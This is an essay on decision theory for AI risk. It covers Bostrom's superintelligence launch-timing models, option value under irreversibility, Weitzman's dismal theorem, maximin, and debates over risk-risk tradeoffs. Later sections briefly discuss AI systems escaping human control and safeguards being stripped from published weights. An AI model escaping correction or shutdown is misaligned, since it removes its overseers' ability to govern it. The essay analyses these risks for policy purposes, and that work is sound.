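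Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a calculation of this kind in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), using American data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, they concluded that the regulator should accept a roughly 25 per cent chance that a useless drug passes. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, the best figure was between 1 and 2 per cent. By this calculation, the conventional 2.5 per cent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. A patient with little to lose should accept a riskier drug, and Bostrom argues that everybody alive is in that position because we will all die.

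### Bostrom's patient and the go/no-go rule

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to persuade people that AI could be dangerous. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) still takes the danger seriously, but it objects to comparing the launch of superintelligence with Russian roulette and compares it instead with a dangerous heart operation. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette risks her life for nothing, whereas a heart patient may die in surgery but will soon die of her illness without it.

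His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

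(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

The figure is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would fall to 33 per cent. If it added two years, the cutoff would be about 5 per cent. The general rule compares death rates and the quality of life before and after:

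*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after.

A 97 per cent risk is the point where average life expectancy stops rising. Bostrom doesn't call that risk acceptable, and the rule leaves out things that most people care about. People may value a distant year less than the next one, and an extra decade probably matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom adds these considerations to his later models, and applying the formulas in his appendices to the choice between now and never gives the following cutoffs.

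| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with value discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and each year is twice as good as now | 72% |
| The same, and extra years are worth gradually less | 61% |

Discounting at 3 per cent a year, a common rate in economics, more than halves the headline figure. The remaining cutoffs are still far above the 5 or 10 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in the survey Jones cites.

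### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose each person has 40 years of life expectancy, and so a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting, and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of research removes 5 percentage points, which easily justifies the wait. Once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, another year removes only about 2 points. A launch would then succeed with a probability of 81 per cent, and a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it is also a loss of about 2 points. After that, waiting lowers a person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

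In general, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The threshold doesn't depend on how high the risk was at the beginning, so a higher starting risk only means a longer wait. The next table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
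|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

An early launch is best when research is slow, because waiting gains little, and a fairly early one is best when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research progresses gradually. With a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. The working paper's table gives 14.3 years, which seems to be a mistake because it repeats the figure for a starting risk of 80 per cent.

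Discounting lengthens most of these waits, because most of the extra centuries of life are far in the future, while the danger of dying at launch is close. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, because people lose more by postponing the launch. Adding risk aversion, with a value taken from studies of how patients weigh longer lives, lengthens it to 8.4 years.

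These adjustments change the best launch date much less than they change the cutoffs for launching now or never. But the risk that remains on the best date is large. With all three adjustments, an initial risk of 50 per cent, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch has a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone. If research removes half the risk each year, the chance is about 4 per cent. The speed of safety research therefore affects the result more than any of the adjustments, and nobody has good evidence about that speed.

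### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a superintelligence exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities to help them. His next model therefore separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes possible from any pause between that point and full deployment. He uses AGI and superintelligence almost interchangeably here. He assumes that after AGI arrives, research removes risk at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years and at 25 per cent a year for the following year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years and to 2 per cent after that.

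Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk is 20 per cent today, falling by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then about 9 months, or 1.3 years if the risk today is 50 per cent. If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, then in the 20 per cent case they would do best to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

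Bostrom's assumptions largely determine how long the pause should be. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results, and these are the points at which he assumes that research slows down. If the fast period lasted four years instead of 16 months, the best pause would often be longer. The argument for pausing late seems sounder than any particular length of pause. It requires only that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, and that they can stop when they reach it. He also has a version in which the launch date depends on safety tests.

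The best date also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. If systems just short of AGI made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, more people would die during the wait and the pause should be shorter. If other research found a treatment for ageing, people could wait longer. In a case where AGI already exists and the risk is 80 per cent, cutting the death rate to its post-launch level lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

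The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease may die during a five-year delay that a healthy teenager would very likely survive, so she should accept more risk to get the technology sooner. Bostrom thinks the same holds for people who are poor or unhappy, because they have less to lose. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best date comes earlier. He also considers the opposite view, that someone who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it because he thinks a life seems complete by then mostly due to the illness and loneliness that old age now brings, which superintelligence is supposed to cure.

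### Jones on growth against extinction

Bostrom's results depend on longer life. Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* allows a comparison between gaining years and gaining money. Jones (2025) summarises its main thought experiment in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to public-affairs executives. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from its historical average of about 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. At 10 per cent, income doubles about every seven years, rather than every 35 or so. How large a risk should people accept in return?

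The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with relative risk aversion. A value of 1, called logarithmic utility, is a standard assumption. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich she already is. Fast growth keeps adding wellbeing without limit, and people would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At a value of 2, one doubling of income provides half of all the extra wellbeing that money could ever bring. People who are rich by historical standards would then gain little from more growth and lose a great deal by dying. With values of 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less. Economists use values across this whole range, so a government can't use the model alone to decide whether to accept a 10 per cent risk.

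Jones then supposes that faster growth also brings cures for cancer and heart disease, and that death rates halve. Even with risk aversion of 3, people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Extra years don't lose their value in the way a fourth television does, and in this model a person cares about her total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. In the terms of risk-risk analysis this is a risk substitution. (In another version of the paper, according to Bostrom's summary, the risk accumulates for as long as people keep the AI running, and longer lives again greatly increase the risk worth taking.)

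Jones and Bostrom use different models, but both find that the case for accepting a large risk is mainly medical. If AI made people rich without helping them live longer, a cautious person in Jones's model would refuse a 3 per cent chance of extinction. The drug lag argument was about drugs that companies had already developed, and it may or may not apply to cures that nobody has yet found.

### What Bostrom leaves out

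Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, so he treats human extinction as being as bad as the deaths of about eight billion individuals. In his simplest model, a one-in-five chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in five, although in the second case the survivors could have children and rebuild. Many living people also want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom allows for love of particular relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, since people who want a safer future for their grandchildren also want a cure for their parents.

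The restriction is deliberate, and Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström noted in his response that it is also unusual for Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 article, showed that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different views of whose lives matter, but a government that gave future generations substantial weight could not adopt the 2026 paper's dates.

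He also declines to make policy recommendations. In his models, one decision-maker sets the launch date, but in reality companies and governments want different dates and none of them controls the outcome. A pause that would help if everyone observed it could backfire in practice, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. For such reasons, he writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

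## The view that irreversible harm calls for precaution

In Bostrom's models people can launch a superintelligence only once, but if they wait a year they can still launch it later. Environmental economists worked out in the 1970s how much that freedom is worth. A government that leaves a canyon alone can still flood it for hydroelectric power next year, but once it floods the canyon it can't get it back. The economists concluded that a positive expected value isn't enough to justify an irreversible step. Other writers want even more caution, either because the worst outcome might be bad enough to outweigh everything else or because nobody can estimate its probability.

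### The value of keeping a choice open

The original argument comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the French economist Claude Henry, who reached the same result independently that year. For example, a project might yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 20 per cent chance of also doing damage of 70 in the second. Nobody can stop the project once it has started. By the start of the second period, everyone will know whether the damage is coming.

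| Choice | If the project is safe (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 70 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead now with a project that people can stop in time | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Going ahead now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is better. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but it lets people start the project only if it turns out to be safe, which is worth 80 per cent of 10, or 8.

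*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines the quasi-option value, the gain from learning while waiting, as the value of waiting when new information will arrive minus the value of waiting when it won't. If people waited and learned nothing, starting in the second period would be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so they would drop the project and get 0. Waiting with new information is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8. People should start at once only if the project's expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of waiting without new information, which is 8 + 0 = 8 here. The expected value is 6, so they should wait.

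The net gain from waiting is only 2, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. Financial economists use a related measure, popularised by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which equals 2 in this example. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger, building on an earlier correction, shows that one measures the value of the information and the other the value of the postponement.

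By the ordinary test, the project is worth starting if the chance of damage is below 29 per cent. If people can wait and learn more, they should start it immediately only if the chance is below 17 per cent. Between those figures, the project passes the ordinary test, but they should still wait. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the person in the example simply maximises the expected total.

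The argument depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If only the project can reveal the danger, waiting is worth nothing and going ahead is worth 6. A trial at a tenth of the scale would then be worth 7.8, provided that it does a tenth of the damage.

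Arrow, Fisher and Henry also dealt mainly with all-or-nothing choices, and their result is less certain to hold when the decision is how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up consumption in one period to have more in another.

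### Delay can be irreversible too

The obvious objection is that a regulator who waits can also cause irreversible harm. Patients die, companies spend money on compliance that they never get back, and a temporary ban may become permanent. The OECD accepts that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, for example when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. The Harvard economist Weitzman describes the same dilemma in climate policy, where emitting greenhouse gases may prove a hugely expensive irreversible mistake, but so may massive investment in clean energy that turns out to be partly unnecessary.

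Deaths during a delay are the most serious of these costs. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 10 deaths in each of two periods but has a 20 per cent chance of killing 70 people in the second. If the government waits, 10 people die in the first period whom the vaccine would have saved. Those deaths are permanent, but even counting them, waiting saves 8 people on average, compared with 6 for vaccinating immediately. Quasi-option value is a separate measure of whether a step takes away later choices. The government can still approve the vaccine after a delay, but it can't undo vaccinating everyone.

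So the argument can hold even though the deaths are permanent, but it might fail if there are enough of them. If the vaccine prevented 12 deaths in each period, going ahead at once would save 10 people on average and waiting would save 9.6. A modest rise in the harm from delay therefore makes going ahead the better choice, and Bostrom thinks delaying superintelligence would do enormous harm.

A ban that becomes permanent is a different problem, because it does take away a later choice. Waiting is worth 8 only if the truth comes out in time and the government then acts on it. If the chance of both is below 75 per cent, going ahead now is better. On these numbers, someone who thinks a pause on AI development has more than a one-in-four chance of never ending should oppose it, even if she is sure that research during the pause would settle the question. A pause could plausibly become permanent,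 because an agency that has built a testing regime has reasons to keep it, and companies that have already paid to comply would like their new competitors to pay as well.

Compliance costs matter less. If a government introduces the billion-dollar testing rule discussed earlier and finds after three years that it achieves nothing, $3 billion has been wasted, but the government can repeal the rule. That loss is a reason to wait before regulating, but a small one if the alternative is harm on the scale of a pandemic. Because both regulating and waiting can have irreversible effects, an analyst has to compare how much each would cost and how much freedom to change course it would remove. She can't use the principle to decide which to favour until she has made that comparison.

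### The dismal theorem

Quasi-option value improves ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) makes the most famous argument that catastrophe can make such analysis fail altogether. He called his result the dismal theorem, and the argument for it has four steps.

1. People judge how dangerous something is from a limited number of observations. These reveal a lot about ordinary outcomes and very little about extreme ones, which are rare by definition.
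2. People therefore don't know how widely the outcomes can vary, and allowing for this makes extremes more likely. Suppose an engineer knows that a river's yearly peak follows a bell curve, and knows its average and its spread. The chance of a flood five standard deviations above the average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the spread from four years of records, standard methods put the chance at about 1 in 270. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that probability shrinks slowly as outcomes get worse.
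3. On the assumptions economists usually make about risk aversion, the harm from losing another dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. To find the expected loss, an analyst multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In Weitzman's model the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the total has no limit. People would give up any amount today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

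More evidence doesn't remove the problem, because the tail stays fat after any finite number of observations. Weitzman applied the theorem to global warming. From 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that eventual warming would exceed 10 °C and about 1 per cent that it would exceed 20 °C. He called the figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the vaguer such small probabilities are, the more they should worry us.

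To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to assume a level of consumption below which people die. He tied this floor to a figure like the value of a statistical life, so the answer depends on that figure. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life on earth. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption for each person, people should give up 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If it is worth 100 times, which is Weitzman's rough figure for an ordinary statistical life, they should give up 33 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is right for such a catastrophe.

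### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, because it holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. The table below uses two of his examples to show how much each tenfold fall in consumption adds to the expected loss, with the first row set to 1.

| Share of consumption lost | Thinner tail, risk aversion 2.5 | Fatter tail, risk aversion 3.5 |
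|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01 | 10 |
| All worse losses together | About 0.001 | No limit |

An analyst can ignore the remotest disasters in the middle column, but they are all that matters in the right-hand column. To find out which is more realistic, Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They were common, and output fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of his observations. But the tail was thin enough that expected losses would become infinite only if risk aversion were about 4 or higher, which is more than economists normally observe. He also argued, from ice-core records, that a doubling of carbon dioxide could plausibly cause at most roughly 12 °C of warming.

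His other objection concerns tiny probabilities. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the earth and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 billion, or 1 in a number with a million zeros. The same reasoning could justify spending all of the world's income to prevent any invented catastrophe. Nordhaus thinks societies tolerate a tiny chance of catastrophe when eliminating it would be prohibitively expensive, and that a realistic model should treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

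Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also puts a ceiling on the value of an extra dollar, because he thinks it makes little sense for that value to rise without limit. With a ceiling, the case for spending nearly all of GDP on climate change disappears, however fat the tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He wrote that assuming a limit removes the infinity, but the answer is then a very large number that depends on a limit nobody understands. Two years later, Weitzman (2011) said he cared far more about the simple ideas behind the theorem than about its particulars. The economist Antony Millner shows that even if a catastrophe is only finitely bad for each person, some standard ways of adding up people's welfare make it infinitely bad for society. He takes this as a reason to change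 how economists add up welfare.

Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions and is a poor basis for policy. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, when a catastrophe is possible and data are scarce, an analysis that excludes the worst outcomes because they are improbable may leave out the largest part of the expected harm. The collapses Nordhaus cites also happened to countries that could trade with and borrow from their neighbours, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that leaves no neighbours.

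Both economists mention AI in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible nightmares, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement". Weitzman felt that climate change was the most worrying, though he admitted this was little more than intuition. He was calmer about genetically modified crops, because evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations without producing a plant that overruns the world, so modified crops probably won't either. He was also calmer about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the earth. Neither reassurance applies to advanced AI, which has no natural precedent and no record of past disasters.

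### Worst cases and when to choose by them

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but defends two narrower ones. His principle for irreversible harm, which follows Arrow and Fisher, holds that society should pay something extra to keep its options open while it learns. Under his principle for catastrophic harm, regulators should take very bad outcomes seriously even when they are unlikely, allow for the further damage that panic and social breakdown would cause, and buy some insurance. A harm can fall under one principle and not the other. Demolishing a historic house is irreversible but hardly a catastrophe, while a flood can kill thousands in a city that is later rebuilt.

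If regulators can't assign any probability to a catastrophe, Sunstein is willing to consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst result of going ahead is −50 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so maximin favours waiting. It would still favour waiting if the chance of damage were one in a million, even though the expected value of going ahead would then be nearly 20 and that of waiting nearly 10. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule, because it would rule out crossing a road to buy lunch.

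Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, tried to say when it is reasonable in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options could lead to results they could hardly accept.

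Gardiner added that the threats have to be realistic, so that nobody can invoke maximin against a merely imagined danger. This rules out the asteroid with odds of one in a number with a million zeros. It also brings back a rough judgement of probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging that it isn't too unlikely. That seems acceptable, because people can often tell a realistic possibility from a fantasy without being able to assign a probability to either.

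Sunstein puts more emphasis on cost. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is far worse than the worst cases under the others and avoiding it is not extremely expensive.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for advanced AI. A person who is comfortable now and expects AI to make her somewhat richer has little to gain, so maximin may suit her. Bostrom's patient has a great deal to gain, because maximin guarantees her only an ordinary death within a few decades. Maximin also gives no guidance if a pause could end with a careless rival losing control of the same technology, because pausing and proceeding then have the same worst case.

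### What is left of the view

The version based on quasi-option value holds up best, because it adds no special aversion to harm to cost-benefit analysis. It only corrects the mistake of comparing acting now with never acting, which ignores the option of acting later. On this version, an analyst should wait when waiting would teach them something useful, acting now would close off choices, and the losses from delay are not too large.

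Sunstein's catastrophic principle holds up as a requirement to include the worst realistic outcomes and give them a high value. The dismal theorem does not hold up if taken literally. Maximin is still justified in the few cases where the threat is realistic, only one option carries it, and avoiding it does not require too great a sacrifice. The claim that any possibility of irreversible harm should block a project fails for the same reason as the strong precautionary principle.

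### Three steps with AI

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. But it can first offer the model through its own service for a year and see how people misuse it. The developer can therefore learn much of what it needs to know before publishing, and the delay mainly hurts researchers and companies that need their own copy. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's valley, so the higher bar should apply. The bar should be lower if a similar model is already public, because holding back then preserves very little. Outsiders may also find some flaws only by examining the weights, which is a reason to give selected researchers access first.

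Deploying a system that the developer can withdraw is closer to the last row of the first table, where acting at once is worth 18 and waiting is worth 8. Release earns the early benefits and reveals problems that tests miss. But withdrawal rarely undoes everything. Someone who misuses the system keeps any instructions they have already obtained, and a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model can't easily give it up. In the example, release is still better than waiting if the developer withdraws the system before 50 of the 70 units of damage have happened. Most commercial uses of AI easily meet this condition, so the precautionary view gives no reason to delay them. The condition is much harder to meet if the system could help someone start an epidemic, or if the developer would lose too much money by switching it off.

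Losing control of a system means that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Nobody would choose this, so the decision is whether to train or deploy a system that might escape control. If the possible damage in the example were 7,000 instead of 70, an ordinary expected-value test would permit the project if the chance of damage were below 1 in 350. Accounting for the option of waiting lowers that threshold to about 1 in 700. Irreversibility therefore makes the test roughly twice as strict, but most of the caution comes from the size of the loss. Both of Sunstein's principles apply, and the catastrophic one matters more in this case.

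Developers can't learn from a loss of control after it happens, so they have to learn from weaker systems and from tests. If they can, the case for waiting is strong, even without assuming infinite losses or applying maximin. If nobody expects to learn much, waiting has no quasi-option value, and the decision depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much would be lost by delaying. Waiting also keeps the choice open only if other developers wait too.

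## The view that the comparison is false

Break-even analysis, Bostrom's launch dates and the precautionary rules all compare one harm with another to judge which is worse. Some philosophers, lawyers and environmental scientists object to this comparison. When they say that two harms can't be compared, they may mean that the harms have no common scale, that nobody has the figures, or that the comparison leaves out a better option, so there is no need to choose between the two. People often treat these as one objection, but each can be true while the others are false, and they call for different responses.

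### Harms without a common scale

Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure". Incomparability is a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, following Chang, calls two things incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers use the two words interchangeably, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. No unit measures both a friendship and a salary, but almost everyone would say that losing a close friend is worse than losing a day's pay.

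The same is true of some harms from AI. A government that wanted to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone might let only one developer train the most powerful models. That would also make it easier for a small group to gain lasting control over everybody else. No unit measures both human survival and political freedom, so the two harms are incommensurable, but they can still be compared in some cases. Certain extinction is worse than a slightly more concentrated software industry, and a lasting dictatorship is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

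The missing scale still matters, because a ranking isn't enough when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and raises the chance of lasting control by a few people by *b*. By the expected-value test, the rule is worthwhile only if

(badness of extinction ÷ badness of lasting control) > *b* ÷ *a*

The government needs to know roughly how many times worse extinction is, not just that it is worse. An official who is sure only that the number lies between 5 and 100 can still decide some cases with invented probabilities.

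| Rule | Fall in chance of extinction | Rise in chance of lasting control by a few | Extinction must be this many times worse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License all large developers | 1 point | 2 points | 2 | Adopt |
| License a single developer | 1 point | 20 points | 20 | Undecided |
| License a single developer that answers only to the president | 0.2 points | 40 points | 200 | Reject |

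In the middle row, the official would still be undecided if someone improved the rule so that it raised the chance of lasting control by 19 points instead of 20. The two options therefore aren't exactly equal, because any improvement to one of two equal options would settle the choice. Chang thinks that options like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers would call them incomparable, or say that the official's standards are vague. On any of these accounts, more analysis of the same kind won't produce an answer. The objection that values don't share a scale is correct for the middle row, but it gives no reason to reject the comparison in the other two.

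### Figures that nobody has

A regulator might have only one team of inspectors. The team could check hospital software that misses diagnoses, which would prevent 200 deaths a year, or test the most powerful AI models, which would lower the yearly chance of human extinction by some small amount. Both benefits can be measured in lives, and about eight billion people are at risk of extinction.

| Assumed fall in the yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented a year | Better use of the team |
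|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Testing models |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Checking hospital software |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Checking hospital software |

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate a figure like the one in the left-hand column. If nobody can, the calculation only restates the analyst's guess with false precision.

Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, warns against this "false certainty of quantification". He distinguishes a concept of risk based on calculation from one based on discussion among the people affected. Nearly a third of the prominent AI principles he examined made risk central, but none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act had the same gap. It let the European Commission add a system to the high-risk list if the danger was "equivalent to or greater than" that of systems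 already on it. The draft listed factors to consider, such as how many people the system might harm and whether the outcome was reversible, but left the comparison to the Commission.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, compares the AI Act with food safety rules. European meat inspectors can measure risk by testing for bacteria such as salmonella. No such test exists for harm to people's fundamental rights, yet the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to estimate its likelihood. Fry argues that for some AI systems nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the harm. Officials then have to decide what counts as a serious risk, and Fry thinks their decisions tend to reflect the interests of people who already have influence.

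This is a good objection to choosing between the two uses of the team by subtraction, but it doesn't show that present harms should come first. A regulator who ignores the extinction row because the figure is unknown is treating it as zero, which is also a guess. It might be better to divide the team or start with work that serves both purposes. For example, if developers had to report serious failures, she would hear about both missed diagnoses and powerful models that behaved dangerously in tests.

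### Trade-offs that a better option would remove

In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) make the most detailed case that regulators seldom have to choose between two risks. They reviewed many supposed trade-offs in the environmental and health literature, asking why regulators had acted, why the action had created a new risk, how the regulators could have avoided it, and whether the case was a good example. They concluded that only a small number were real trade-offs. In many, a safer alternative had been available at the time of the decision, and in some the new risk had never appeared.

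Lofstedt and Schlag describe two of the disputed cases. One was the claim that banning asbestos brake linings would kill drivers by leaving them with worse brakes, for which Hansen and colleagues saw too little evidence. The other was the deaths of clean-up workers at toxic-waste sites, which they called hypothetical because no statistics existed. (Their own notes list two studies that estimate those deaths, so they presumably meant that nobody had counted them.)

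Graham and Wiener replied in the same journal that Hansen and colleagues had selected and classified their cases badly and were "simply incorrect in their dismissal of several cases". They said the critics had overlooked a longer discussion of the brakes in *Risk vs. Risk* and another in a federal appeals court's 1991 decision on the asbestos ban. They also argued that a trade-off is still real when a better alternative exists, just as climate change is a real risk even though cleaner energy could prevent it. They added that the alternatives have side effects too. Hansen and colleagues had suggested ethanol as a substitute for MTBE, a petrol additive, without mentioning that farmers might clear forests to grow the corn.

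Hansen and Tickner (2008) answered in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) wrote a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Graham and Wiener still held that the charge of bad examples was unfounded.

Part of this dispute is about words. Regulators could have protected children from airbags by telling parents to seat children in the back. Hansen and colleagues would conclude that there was no real trade-off, while Graham and Wiener would say that someone had to notice the trade-off before anyone could look for a better option. Both sides want regulators to check for new risks and look for ways around them. They disagree about whether such risks are an argument against precaution, and here Hansen and colleagues seem to have the better case. If officials could have avoided many of these harms, finding one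 is usually a reason to try redesigning the rule before dropping it. Graham and Wiener are right that the redesigned rule needs the same scrutiny.

Ordinary people sometimes reject a framing that experts have accepted. Lofstedt and Schlag mention a study that asked the British public to weigh the risks of nuclear power against those of climate change. Many people would accept nuclear power on those terms, but most found the two about equally troubling and preferred renewable energy. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Risk-Risk Analysis, and Other 'Cost-Benefit Cousins'* recommends rejecting such framings in general. The group, which favours stronger regulation in the United States, accepts that trade-offs occur but thinks the way analysts organise what they know often creates the appearance of one. Borsuk and colleagues reply that a well-designed risk-risk analysis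 compares many options, not just two.

The choice about AI is usually framed as whether a developer should release a powerful model or withhold it. If the developer releases it, some patients gain a treatment, while other people, who may gain nothing and never consented, face the danger of an attack. A total of lives saved and lost doesn't show that these are different people. It also leaves out options in between. The developer could give the model only to vetted hospitals and drug companies, or train a narrower model that helps to design medicines but can't plan an attack. Patients might keep much of the benefit while everyone else faced less danger. But a narrower model might discover fewer drugs, and whoever decides which organizations qualify for access would gain power over them. These options are probably better than either extreme, but a regulator can't know that without comparing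 their risks as well.

### Side effects counted on one side only

A comparison can also be false because the analyst has left out some of a rule's effects. For *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, a 2002 law review article, Rascoff and Revesz read the leading scholarship, court opinions and proposed legislation on the subject. They found that almost all of it covered the harm a rule might do by accident but not the accidental good. One of their examples is a stricter limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air but also greatly reduced deaths from accidental carbon monoxide poisoning and from suicide.

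Rascoff and Revesz attribute the bias to the history of risk-risk analysis, which developed during two American campaigns against regulation, one after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the other after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. The agencies tended to overlook both good and bad side effects, and the White House office that reviewed their work, which critics widely saw as hostile to regulation, raised only the bad ones. That office suspended the review of workplace air limits that Arnold describes. According to Rascoff and Revesz, it backed down within days of a Senate hearing, and congressional auditors found that it had misapplied the method.

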